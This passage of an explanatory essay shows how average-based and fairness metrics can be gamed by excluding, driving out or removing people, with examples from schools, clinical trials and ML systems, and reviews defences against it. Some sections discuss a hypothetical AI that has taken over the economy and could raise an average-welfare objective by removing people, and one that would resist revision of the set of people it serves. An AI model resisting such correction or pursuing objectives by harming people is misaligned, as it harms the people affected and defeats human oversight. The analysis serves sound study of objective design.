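The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete tool trained on tweets in African-American and Standard American English. A thousand online workers typed out assigned tweets using the tool, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Results for the Standard American English tweets were slightly worse. If the same number of new users joined each round, that rise in retention would double the African-American English group's eventual size, from 3.3 to 6.7 times the number joining each round.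 But the retention figures come from survey answers, and the researchers simulated the changes over time. Because the workers were copying assigned tweets, they also may not have used the dialect themselves.

The method can confuse a badly served minority with corrupted data, since both produce large losses. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions. It also counts only current users. Serving the worst-off users better makes them less likely to leave, but if they all leave anyway, the worst-case loss also falls, so a system that planned many rounds ahead could still lower that loss by driving them out.

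Common fairness rules don't reliably prevent the loop. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) studied several of them in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, including rules that give both groups the same rate of positive decisions or the same rate of false positives. Under fairly mild conditions, once one group's share of users starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking. If $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the retention rates at which the two groups settle, the ratio of their sizes approaches

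$$\frac{b_a}{b_b}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_b}{1-\pi_a}$$

If two groups gain equal numbers of newcomers but have retention rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the first ends up twice as large as the second. A rule prevents this only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. When errors drive people away, equal error rates keep each group's share of the population in line with its share of newcomers. Equal error rates may not help when loan applicants leave because the lender rejected them.

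Zhang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and a well-known set of American income records. The income records contain no departures, so the researchers had to simulate them. A company can equalize error rates by making its service worse for the better-served group, and group shares don't show this harm.

### Fairness audits and missing groups

A company can compare error rates only for groups it has data on, and some audits give it a reason to have less data. If an audit reports the largest gap in error rates between any two groups, leaving out a group can lower that gap but never raise it. Suppose four groups have error rates of 5, 6, 7 and 15 per cent, so the largest gap is 10 percentage points. If the company stops recording the information that identifies the fourth group and leaves its members out of the comparison, the gap falls to 2 points, but those members still face an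 error rate of 15 per cent.

Merging groups has nearly the same effect. If the third group has 950 people and the fourth has 50, combining them gives a joint error rate of 7.4 per cent and a gap of 2.4 points.

The incentive is strongest for small groups, because small samples make gaps look larger than they are. Suppose a system makes errors 10 per cent of the time with each of ten groups, and the audit tests 25 people from each. The largest gap between groups would average around 18 percentage points by chance alone. With 2,500 people per group, it would average under 2. A company with a fair system can therefore pass by testing a hundred times as many people, which is expensive, or by collecting no data on small groups, which costs nothing. If the system is worse for a small group, collecting more data only makes the failure harder to dispute.

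Auditors can reasonably set a minimum group size to avoid false alarms, as Texas did for its school ratings. But this gives a company with slightly too few people from a badly served group a reason not to find more. Missing data alone does not prove gaming, since privacy law or users' reluctance may explain why a company doesn't record ethnicity or disability. It would be more suspicious if the company stopped collecting data on a group after a poor trial result but kept collecting it on groups that did well.

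### AI planners scored on equality

Researchers also test AI systems as planners that divide resources among others, and often judge them by the Gini coefficient. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 leading language models assign mathematics and research questions to 12 smaller models, treating each assignment as a job opportunity. The score is the return on investment (correct answers divided by the cost of producing them) multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient of jobs received. Giving most of the work to the best recipients raises the return but also raises the Gini coefficient.

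| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the recipient with fewest jobs | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Only the recipients with the highest returns | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best language model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring language model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Two simple rules beat every language model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency over equality by default. Threatening the models with penalties for inequality raised equality, measured as one minus the Gini coefficient, by 0.08 on average, but lowered the return.

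The 12 recipients are fixed, and those who get no work count as zeros in the Gini. Leaving them out would lower the Gini, just as leaving out people with no income would lower an income Gini.

The second allocator's 0.25 matches an even split among 3 of the 12 recipients. If it could remove the nine idle recipients from the list, its Gini would fall to zero and its score would rise to about 122, more than three times the best score in the table. The return would not change, because idle recipients produce no answers and incur no costs.

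The tax planner in *LLM Economist* has a different objective. It sets tax rates for 100 simulated workers by default, and the experiments score it by dividing each worker's utility by their pre-tax income and adding up the results. The number of workers is fixed here too. If the planner could change it, removing a worker would raise the sum only if that worker's utility was negative. This can happen because the formula for utility subtracts the burden of work and, in one version, a penalty for dissatisfaction with the tax system. A worker with a utility of −2 lowers the sum by 0.02 if their income is 100 and by 0.2 if it is 10, so the planner would gain most from removing low-paid workers with negative utility. The score is undefined for someone who earns nothing, so a programmer has to leave such people out or give them an artificial income.

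In some runs of the simulation, workers vote each year on whether to replace the planner, which provides some check on it. But in a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and left the third about 25 per cent worse off. The check would be weaker still if the planner could also remove voters.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) train groups of agents to cooperate in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The Gini is only a yardstick for their results. The training objective adds up a function of each agent's expected reward $x$:

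$$U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad U_1(x) = \ln x$$

A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to agents with low rewards. In two simulated games about harvesting apples and keeping a river clean, it generally made the distribution more equal, but training became unstable when $\alpha$ was above 1.

The set of agents doesn't change during a game. An example with two agents, whose rewards are 1 and 4, shows that the effect of changing the set would depend on $\alpha$.

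| Sum of $U_\alpha$ | Both agents | Only the richer | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

When $\alpha$ is above 1, every term is negative, so removing any agent raises the sum, removing the poorest raises it most, and the sum is highest with no agents at all. Xu and colleagues tested a value of 1.5. The negative terms are harmless when the number of agents is fixed, because adding the same constant to every term changes no decision. When the number can vary, the constant affects decisions and works like the critical level in population ethics. If a designer added 1 to each term at $\alpha = 2$, agents with rewards above 1 would be worth keeping, but the system would still gain from removing any agent with a reward below 1.

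None of these experiments gives the AI a way to remove people, so none of them can show whether it would.

### A powerful system with an average to maximise

Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a more extreme case in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine an AI that has taken control of the economy and maximises human welfare by a formula its designers chose. Maximising total utility would lead to the vast population of the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the utility of the worst-off person would lead the AI to redistribute until everyone consumed the same. Maximising average utility at each moment would favour a small population, which they write could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing".

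An intermediate objective can also give population size some weight. One example is average utility multiplied by $N^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of people and $\beta$ lies between 0 (the average view) and 1 (the total view). For the earlier planner that divides 1,600 units of consumption equally, the best population is 217 people when $\beta$ is 0.5. Starting from 100 people, the planner would gain from having fewer if $\beta$ were below 0.36, so a small weight on population size is not enough to protect people.

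In today's economy, removing people also removes what they produce, which gives a planner some reason to keep them. Growiec and Prettner assume that the AI automates all work, so output no longer depends on the number of people. Each person then uses resources without adding any, and the planner loses this reason to keep them. Growiec and Prettner's formula multiplies utility by the probability that humanity survives, which discourages extinction but would not stop the AI from removing most of the population.

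The argument assumes a takeover and an AI that pursues one explicit formula exactly, whereas developers train current language models on a mixture of goals that nobody has written down as a single welfare function. It also depends on averaging over the people alive at each moment rather than over whole lives. It is stronger evidence against using this objective than for any forecast about AI.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested defining in advance the set of humans an AI should serve, and revising that set periodically. If the dead stay in the set with an income of zero, killing the 80 poorer residents of the hypothetical town lowers its average income from 16 to 8 instead of raising it to 40. But if a revision removes the dead, an AI that killed the 80 a year earlier would have an average of 8 for that year and 40 for every year after. Revising the set less often would delay that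 gain, but it would also leave newborn children uncounted for longer.

A designer could instead have the AI judge all future outcomes by the list in force when it makes each decision. The AI would then gain nothing from people dying before the list is revised, but it would have a reason to prevent the revision, because people added to the list would compete for resources with those already on it. Growiec and Prettner describe the general tendency of a system that optimises its present goals to resist any change to them. Hibbard's proposal therefore needs people to control the list in a way the AI cannot block.

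Peter Eckersley, also a computer scientist, drew a different lesson from population ethics. He argued that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have one definite objective, because no single ranking of populations satisfies every strong moral intuition. The system could use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. For example, an AI that acted only when average and total income both improved would not remove the town's 80 poorer residents, because the total would fall by half. The system could instead spread its confidence over several complete rankings. Eckersley also showed that the impossibility results imply a minimum amount of uncertainty.

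The protection is weaker than it looks, because removing a person with no income raises average income and leaves total income unchanged, so neither measure ranks the removal as worse. Partial rankings also leave many ordinary choices undecided, so the AI needs a default for those cases. Doing nothing, an obvious default, can be deadly when people need medicine or food.

Spreading confidence over several rankings avoids the deadlock but requires a common scale. In income units, removing the 80 people raises the average by 24 and lowers the total by 800, so an AI that adds up the weighted changes would keep them if it gave the total a weight of just 3 per cent. In percentage terms, the average rises by 150 per cent and the total falls by 50 per cent, so the AI would keep them only if it gave the total a weight of more than 75 per cent.

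## Defences and what each one costs

Medical researchers were fixing in advance whom to count before Hibbard proposed deciding in advance whom an AI should serve. They list a drug trial's participants at the start and count all of them at the end, including those who stopped taking the drug partway through. Schools, statistics offices and AI developers can use such a roster too, along with several other defences. Each defence leaves some way to manipulate the figure, and most require extra money or sacrifice some accuracy or fairness.

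### Rosters and the clinical trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the treatment, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. They stay comparable only if the researchers keep everyone in the comparison. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, defines an *intention-to-treat analysis* as one that includes every randomised participant and keeps each one in the group they were randomly assigned to.

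Suppose 100 patients take a useless drug, another 100 take a placebo, and 30 in each group get worse. Ten of the 30 in the drug group feel so ill that they stop taking it. If the researchers leave those ten out, 20 of the remaining 90 got worse, or 22 per cent, compared with 30 per cent on the placebo. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps them in and gives 30 per cent for both groups.

Cherubini's *Deviation from intention to treat analysis in randomised trials* found that trials that depart from intention-to-treat analysis tend to report larger effects. Trials that used a "modified" version of the analysis had odds ratios that were on average 0.80 times those in standard trials. If a standard trial found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 10 per cent, a modified one would typically report a cut of 28 per cent. These comparisons are between different trials, which may differ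 in other ways. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of several such comparisons, found that missing patients were associated with exaggerated effects in some and understated effects in others. Trials that lost more than a fifth of their patients did not report clearly larger effects than the rest.

Researchers can also claim to follow the rule when they don't. *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* reports that 83 per cent of trials published in four leading medical journals in 2008 claimed an intention-to-treat analysis, up from 48 per cent in 1999. Of the trials that made the claim, 22 per cent in 2008 and 13 per cent in 1999 had left out participants who never received their treatment, though the difference could be due to chance. The CONSORT guide now advises researchers to avoid labels such as "modified intention-to-treat"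 and to state exactly whom each analysis includes.

Publishing the starting number makes omissions easier to spot. *Matters arising*, a letter about a small trial of a treatment for blood clots in the lungs, points out that the researchers randomised 22 patients but analysed 19. One of the three left out had stopped treatment because of severe chest pain, which the treatment may have caused. For one group, the trial's diagram showed 13 patients in the analysis, but its text gave 12.

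The main drawback of intention-to-treat is that it measures the effect of being assigned a treatment, not of taking it. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death from 20 to 10 per cent, but half of the patients assigned to it never take it. If they have the same underlying risk as the others, the death rate in the assigned group will be 15 per cent, which understates what the drug can do. Dodd, White and Williamson (2017), in *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, warn that simply excluding patients who departed from their assigned treatment usually introduces new biases, and recommend statistical methods that try to correct for them. Judging a school by its roster has the same drawback, because the result includes pupils who left after a month.

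### Births and newcomers

Unlike a trial, which eventually stops recruiting, a town keeps gaining babies and immigrants. Suppose 25 people with incomes of 4 move into the hypothetical town of 100. Mean income among residents falls from 16 to 13.6, while the mean over the original roster stays at 16. The roster mean correctly reflects that none of the original residents became poorer. But if a council's target is based on that mean, helping the newcomers does not improve its result, and the council could improve it by moving money from them to people on the roster.

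A figure based on a roster also depends more and more on estimated values as members die or leave. If 2 per cent go each year, 18 per cent will have gone after ten years.

One defence is to start a new roster every year. Everyone who arrives that year goes on the roster and stays on it, whatever happens to them later. The council then can't gain by driving people out, but it can still gain by keeping poor people from arriving, because people who never arrive aren't on any roster. A school can likewise tell a weak pupil's parents, before the child enrols, that another school would suit the child better.

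The choice of roster is also a judgement about who matters. Kanbur and Mukherjee, whose measure keeps the dead in the population, call it "a deeply normative concept" and ask whether deaths from poverty in the Middle Ages should count towards poverty today. They count only people born within the last 80 years or so, which deals with births automatically but doesn't settle how to treat immigrants. A target-setter who combines old and new lists into one score also has to decide whether adding a poor newcomer makes the score better or worse. On critical-level views, the answer depends on a threshold.

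### Imputed values

A roster is useful only if everyone on it has a value, including people who have left. Suppose 40 of the town's 80 poor residents leave, and the remaining 60 people have a total income of 1,200.

| Income assigned to the 40 who left | Mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| None (left out of the figure) | 20 | 0.333 |
| Their last income, 10 | 16 | 0.300 |
| Zero | 12 | 0.600 |
| The mean of those who stayed, 20 | 20 | 0.280 |

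Counting each person who left at their last income restores both original figures, so the council gains nothing from the departures. Counting them at the average income of the people who stayed makes the council look best. It gives the same mean as leaving them out, and it lowers the Gini below its true starting value because it adds 40 people to the middle of the distribution.

Counting people who leave at their last recorded income can be gamed when incomes are about to change. If a factory is closing and 40 workers' incomes will drop from 10 to 4, the true mean will fall from 16 to 13.6. A council that persuades those workers to leave the week before keeps the reported mean at 16. Trial researchers call this way of counting *last observation carried forward*, and the CONSORT guide lists it as an inadequate way to fill gaps. In a trial for a disease that steadily worsens, patients who drop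 out early are counted at the better scores they had at the start, so a drug can seem to slow the disease because its side effects make patients drop out.

Assigning zero income to people who leave removes that opportunity and gives the council a strong reason to keep them. But it counts someone who left for a better job as destitute, and a council could improve its figure by making it harder to move away. Economists face the same choice between neutrality and a penalty when they impute incomes to people who died early.

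Finding the missing people is usually better than estimating their incomes. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide for planning trials, notes that imputation avoids bias only under strong assumptions, whereas collecting outcomes from everyone, whether or not they followed the treatment, avoids the problem. Finding people can be expensive, because a town would have to trace them across the country or get permission to link its register to tax records.

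### The 95 per cent rule in American schools

American law uses a cheaper defence, a minimum denominator. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 requires states to test at least 95 per cent of all pupils, and of each group of pupils, every year. When a state calculates a school's achievement for its rating, it must divide by 95 per cent of the eligible pupils or by the number who took the test, whichever is greater. If $N$ pupils should take the test and $T$ of them do, the pass rate is

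$$\frac{\text{number who pass}}{\max(0.95N,\;T)}$$

Suppose 80 of a school's 100 pupils would pass and the school keeps some of the other 20 away.

| Failing pupils kept away | Pass rate without the floor | Pass rate with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| 20 | 100% | 84.2% |

The first five absences raise the rate as much as they would have without the rule, and further ones add nothing. A school can gain at most a nineteenth of its true pass rate, but that can be enough to lift it over a nearby threshold. The school described earlier could still make the three exemptions it needed to reach 70 per cent. The floor also doesn't cover pupils who leave the school altogether, because they no longer count in $N$.

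The formula also does not penalise a school for keeping a sixth or a twentieth failing pupil away. Under the previous law, a school that tested fewer than 95 per cent of its pupils failed automatically. The 2015 act lets each state decide how to take low participation into account (Education Week, 2018). Education Week (2017) reported that New Mexico planned to lower a low-participation school's letter grade by one, and that Tennessee planned to give it an F for achievement. These penalties discourage large-scale exclusion, which worried an analyst quoted by Education Week (2016), but they also punish schools whose pupils stay away for reasons of their own.

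That problem can be large in Minnesota, where parents may withdraw a child from state tests and the state's rating system then counts the child as "not proficient", according to Parra (2026) in *Minnesota Student Assessments*. This goes beyond the federal minimum because it applies to every child who opts out. The published test results leave out pupils who did not take the tests, as American Experiment's *Majority of Minnesota students still below grade-level in reading and math* notes, so a school can have two very different proficiency rates. *The Opt-Out Paradox* (2025) gives both rates for one school.

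| One Minnesota school, one subject | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils expected to take the test | 341 | 335 |
| Pupils who took it | 167 | 187 |
| Proficient, as a share of those tested | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Proficient, with opt-outs counted as not proficient | 29.5% | 32.3% |

The two rates moved in opposite directions. A larger share of pupils took the test in 2024, which raised the second rate even though a smaller share of those tested were proficient. Neither change shows whether teaching improved.

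*MN test scores unreliable as student opt-out rates triple since 2019*, from FOX 9, also reports that the share of tests missing the 95 per cent participation threshold, counted by school and grade, rose from under 4 per cent before the pandemic to 11.5 per cent in 2025. Suburban and rural schools had more refusals, while schools in Minneapolis and St. Paul were more affected by ordinary absence. Nothing in these figures suggests that schools arranged the absences. As more families opt out, whether a school meets a rule meant to stop it from hiding weak pupils depends increasingly on what parents think of testing.

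The floor was still in force in April 2026, when Rooney (2026), an official at the Department of Education, restated it in a letter to Texas. The state had asked to exempt campuses where at least 90 per cent of pupils have the most significant cognitive disabilities. In its *Waiver Request for Special Campus Accountability Requirements* (2025), the Texas Education Agency argued that some of these pupils cannot take even the alternative test, and that many need more than four or five years to graduate. The argument about graduation concerns a different count of pupils, because the law judges high schools by the share of each entering cohort that graduates within four years. Texas then found that no campus met the criteria it had set, so the department asked it to withdraw the request.

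Other changes have reduced the rule's importance. In June 2026 the department let Indiana base only 10 per cent of a high school's rating on standardised tests and 10 per cent on graduation (Stone and Sawchuk, 2026, *Trump Admin. Issues Broadest Waiver Yet on School Accountability, Funding*). Indiana's high schools will have less to gain from keeping weak pupils out of a test, but the other 80 per cent, which may include advanced courses and workforce credentials, could reward other kinds of selection. The department has also suspended its comprehensive reviews of how states carry out the law, according to Klein (2026) in *Ed. Dept. Isn't Ensuring States Get Reliable Chronic Absence Data, Watchdog Says*. It is therefore less likely to notice a state that applies the floor badly.

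### Bounds

Instead of choosing one value for the missing people, a statistician can report every result that the missing data allow. If a share $s$ of the population is missing, the others have a mean of $m_R$, and each missing value lies between $L$ and $U$, the true mean lies between

$$(1-s)\,m_R + sL \quad\text{and}\quad (1-s)\,m_R + sU$$

In the town, 40 per cent of incomes are missing and the others average 20. If the missing incomes can be anything from 0 to 40, the mean is between 12 and 28. The Gini ranges from 0.26 if everyone who left has 40 to 0.60 if they all have nothing. These ranges include the original values of 16 and 0.30, along with many others.

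The economist Charles Manski, who developed this approach from the late 1980s, argues that researchers should start with the range that requires no assumptions about the missing people and then show how each added assumption narrows it. If the people who left the town are on average no richer than those who stayed, the mean is at most 20. If tax records instead show that 20 of the people who left still have 10, and nothing is known about the other 20, the mean is between 14 and 22. Readers can then reject an assumption and see how much wider the range becomes.

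Incomes have no natural maximum, so the upper bound on the mean is infinite. Bounds work better for pass rates, which can't go above 100 per cent, and for medians. The town's median is between 10 and 40, whatever the missing people earn. At the Minnesota school, about 101 pupils were proficient in 2023 and 174 did not take the test, so the true rate was between 30 and 81 per cent. In 2024 it was between 32 and 76 per cent. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the test results do not show whether the school got better or worse.

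Comparisons between groups can sometimes be more precise. Suppose a school tests a new programme on 100 pupils, of whom 90 take the exam and 63 pass. Of 100 similar pupils outside the programme, 80 take it and 48 pass. Without assumptions about how the absent pupils would have done, the programme's effect on the pass rate could be anything from −5 to +25 percentage points. A method published by the economist David Lee in 2009 assumes that the programme never makes a pupil less likely to take the exam. It then removes 10 exam-takers from the programme group so that both groups have 80. Removing 10 who passed leaves 53 passes out of 80, and removing 10 who failed leaves 63. The other group's pass rate is 60 per cent, so the effect is between about +6 and +19 points for pupils who would have taken the exam either way. The assumption fails if the school uses the programme to keep weak pupils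 out of the exam.

An official can game bounds by quoting only the favourable end, or by losing so much data that no one can prove a bad result. A target-setter can prevent both by judging the official on the unfavourable end. This treats each missing person as the worst possible case, so it has the same drawbacks as imputing zero.

### Splitting a change into its parts

*Decomposition* leaves the published figure alone and shows where a change in it came from. The stayers-and-leavers method described earlier needs to follow individuals. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method that needs only the size and mean of each group. If group $g$ has a population share of $p_g$ and a mean of $m_g$, and primes mark the later date, the change in the overall mean is

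$$\underbrace{\sum_g (p'_g-p_g)\,\frac{m_g+m'_g}{2}}_{\text{composition}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_g (m'_g-m_g)\,\frac{p_g+p'_g}{2}}_{\text{within groups}}$$

Suppose 40 of the town's poor residents leave and the incomes of the 40 who stay fall from 10 to 9. Mean income rises from 16 to 19.33. The poor group's share of the population falls from 0.8 to 0.667 and the rich group's rises by the same amount, so the composition part is 0.133 × (40 − 9.5), or +4.07. The within-group part is −1 × 0.733, or −0.73. Together they account for the 3.33 rise in the published mean, even though no remaining resident's income rose and the poor residents' incomes fell.

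The method takes little effort, but its accuracy depends on how the groups are drawn. If 40 of the 80 poor residents had incomes of 6 and the other 40 had incomes of 14, the departure of the poorer 40 would have raised the group's mean from 10 to 14. The decomposition would show a within-group gain of 2.93, though everyone who stayed had the same income as before. Finer groups reduce this error until they become too small to give reliable means.

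Kitagawa's formula is even more misleading when people move between groups. When the person with 30 moves to the poorer group in the earlier Will Rogers example, the formula gives a within-group gain of 5.5 and a composition loss of 5.5. An official could announce the gain and blame the loss on demography, although nobody had become richer or poorer. To prevent this, the analyst has to sort people by something that nobody can change later, such as their group at the start. Researchers did this in China when they classified households by their registration in 2002. The drawback is that such groups gradually stop matching the places and services that officials manage.

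### Sharing responsibility for pupils who move

The January count in England gives a pupil's whole result to one school. FFT Education Datalab has proposed giving each school a share of every pupil's result in proportion to the time the pupil spent there. If $t_i$ is the share of secondary education that pupil $i$ spent at a school and $y_i$ is the pupil's result, the school's score is

$$\frac{\sum_i t_i\,y_i}{\sum_i t_i}$$

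Suppose 100 pupils start at a school, 70 of them will pass, and the school pushes out ten who will fail.

| Rule | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone who started counts fully | 70% |
| Only pupils present at the end count | 77.8% |
| Time-weighted, leavers go after four of five years | 71.4% |
| Time-weighted, leavers go after one of five years | 76.1% |

The rule removes most of the reward for late exits, which do the most harm to a pupil's exam preparation. It also protects schools that accept such pupils, because if a pupil arrives for the final year, only a fifth of the result counts towards the new school's score. But a school that can tell early on which pupils will fail still has nearly as much to gain from getting them to leave in the first year. A good school's score can also suffer because a pupil's next school taught them badly. Officials have to trace pupils who never sit an exam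 and decide what result to give them.

American law uses thresholds instead. A school's rating leaves out the scores of pupils who attended it for less than half of the school year, although its public report card must include them. A pupil who spends 45 per cent of the year at each of two schools therefore counts towards neither rating. If a high school pupil attends for less than half a year and then leaves without a diploma, the school district assigns the failure either to the school where the pupil spent most of their time or to the last one they attended. Time-weighting would avoid having to choose one school, but the calculation would be more complicated and parents may find it hard to check.

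Income per natural applies a similar principle to countries, but it assigns all of a person's income to their country of birth.

### Publishing counts beside rates

When 40 poor residents leave the town, the headcount ratio drops from 80 to 67 per cent. A reader who also sees that the population fell from 100 to 60 will at least ask where the others went. Publishing both numbers takes almost no extra work and requires no agreement on the missing people's incomes.

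However, totals alone are easy to game. If 40 people who are not poor replace the 40 poor people who left, the population is still 100 and the number of poor people has halved, just as if 40 residents had escaped poverty. The office therefore needs to publish arrivals and departures too. Clinical trials track participants with a standard flow diagram, which shows how many were randomised, received the treatment, dropped out and entered the analysis, with reasons for the losses. A school could do the same, starting with the pupils who enrolled in the first year and accounting for each one until the exam.

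Counts also don't separate gaming from ordinary movement, and small ones can identify people. If a village reports that two disabled pupils left its school, the neighbours know who they are. Offices often suppress small numbers for this reason, but doing so can also hide the exclusion of people in small groups.

### Fixing the unit in advance

A government that has to announce its unit of analysis, equivalence scale and poverty line before the data arrive cannot try several and publish the best. Trial researchers commit to their methods in advance with a *statistical analysis plan*. The CONSORT guide asks them to justify any departure from the plan and to say which analyses they planned and which they added later. It also shows how repeated testing raises the overall risk of a false positive, which reaches about 19 per cent when a researcher tests accumulating data five times with a 5 per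 cent risk each time.

Committing to a unit in advance does not help if officials can already predict which one will produce more favourable figures. When marriage is declining, a government that wants high growth in average income can choose households or persons over tax units ten years ahead. Advance commitment also does not stop people from changing their living arrangements, as when two pensioners register at the same address to get a subsidy.

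A fixed unit can also become outdated. Singapore's old Gini omitted a growing number of retired households, so it would have become less and less informative if kept for consistency. Publishing the old and new versions side by side for several years, as Singapore now does, allows improvements without letting anyone present the switch as progress. But the statistics office has to maintain two series and explain to the public why they differ.

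### Independent enumeration

Many of the exclusions described earlier were possible because the people judged by a figure also decided who was counted in it. A school can't keep weak pupils out of its results by exempting them if an outside examiner decides on exemptions.

A second count can also estimate how many people the first one missed. Suppose the council lists 60 residents, independent enumerators find 50, and 30 names are on both lists. The enumerators found half of the people on the council's list. If they were equally likely to find everyone else, they found half of the whole town, which must have about 100 residents:

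$$\hat N = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

Census offices use a version of this method to check their own coverage. But people who avoid one count, such as migrants without papers, tend to avoid the other, so the two lists overlap more than they should and the estimate is too low.

An independent count also needs protection from the government that funds it. *Federal Data Are Disappearing as Statistical Agencies Face Budget Cuts*, from the Washington policy institute CBPP, lists underfunding and politicisation of the US census, threats to the independence of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau, and proposals to make surveys voluntary and limit follow-up visits. Those proposals could reduce coverage without anyone altering a number, because people who are hard to reach would drop out. An outside count also cannot prevent real removals. If the council drives 40 of the town's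 100 residents out, even an honest enumerator will count only 60.

### Matching defences to manipulations

A target-setter needs several defences, because those that protect against departures do little about a change of unit or a badly run census. The table shows which defences limit each manipulation, which only reveal it, and what remains possible with them in place.

| Manipulation | Defences that limit it | Defences that make it visible | What remains possible |
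|---|---|---|---|
| Poor residents die or leave | Roster with imputed values | Counts of departures, decomposition, bounds | Departures timed just before incomes fall |
| Well-off newcomers replace them | Roster | Counts of arrivals, decomposition | Neglect of newcomers, or keeping poor people from arriving |
| People stay but drop out of the data | Independent enumeration, denominator floor | Counts of people tested or surveyed, bounds | Exclusions of up to 5 per cent under the US school rule, and people who avoid every count |
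| Officials move people between groups | Groups fixed at the start, one figure for everyone | Counts for each group | Use of groups that no longer match current conditions |
| A school pushes out weak pupils | Time-weighted responsibility | Counts of leavers by year | Early exits and refused admissions |
| Officials choose the unit after seeing the results | Unit fixed in advance | Old and new series side by side | A unit chosen early because its trend is predictable |
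| People regroup into different households | Results for the households that existed at the start | Income per person beside household figures | Real changes in living costs that the original households no longer reflect |
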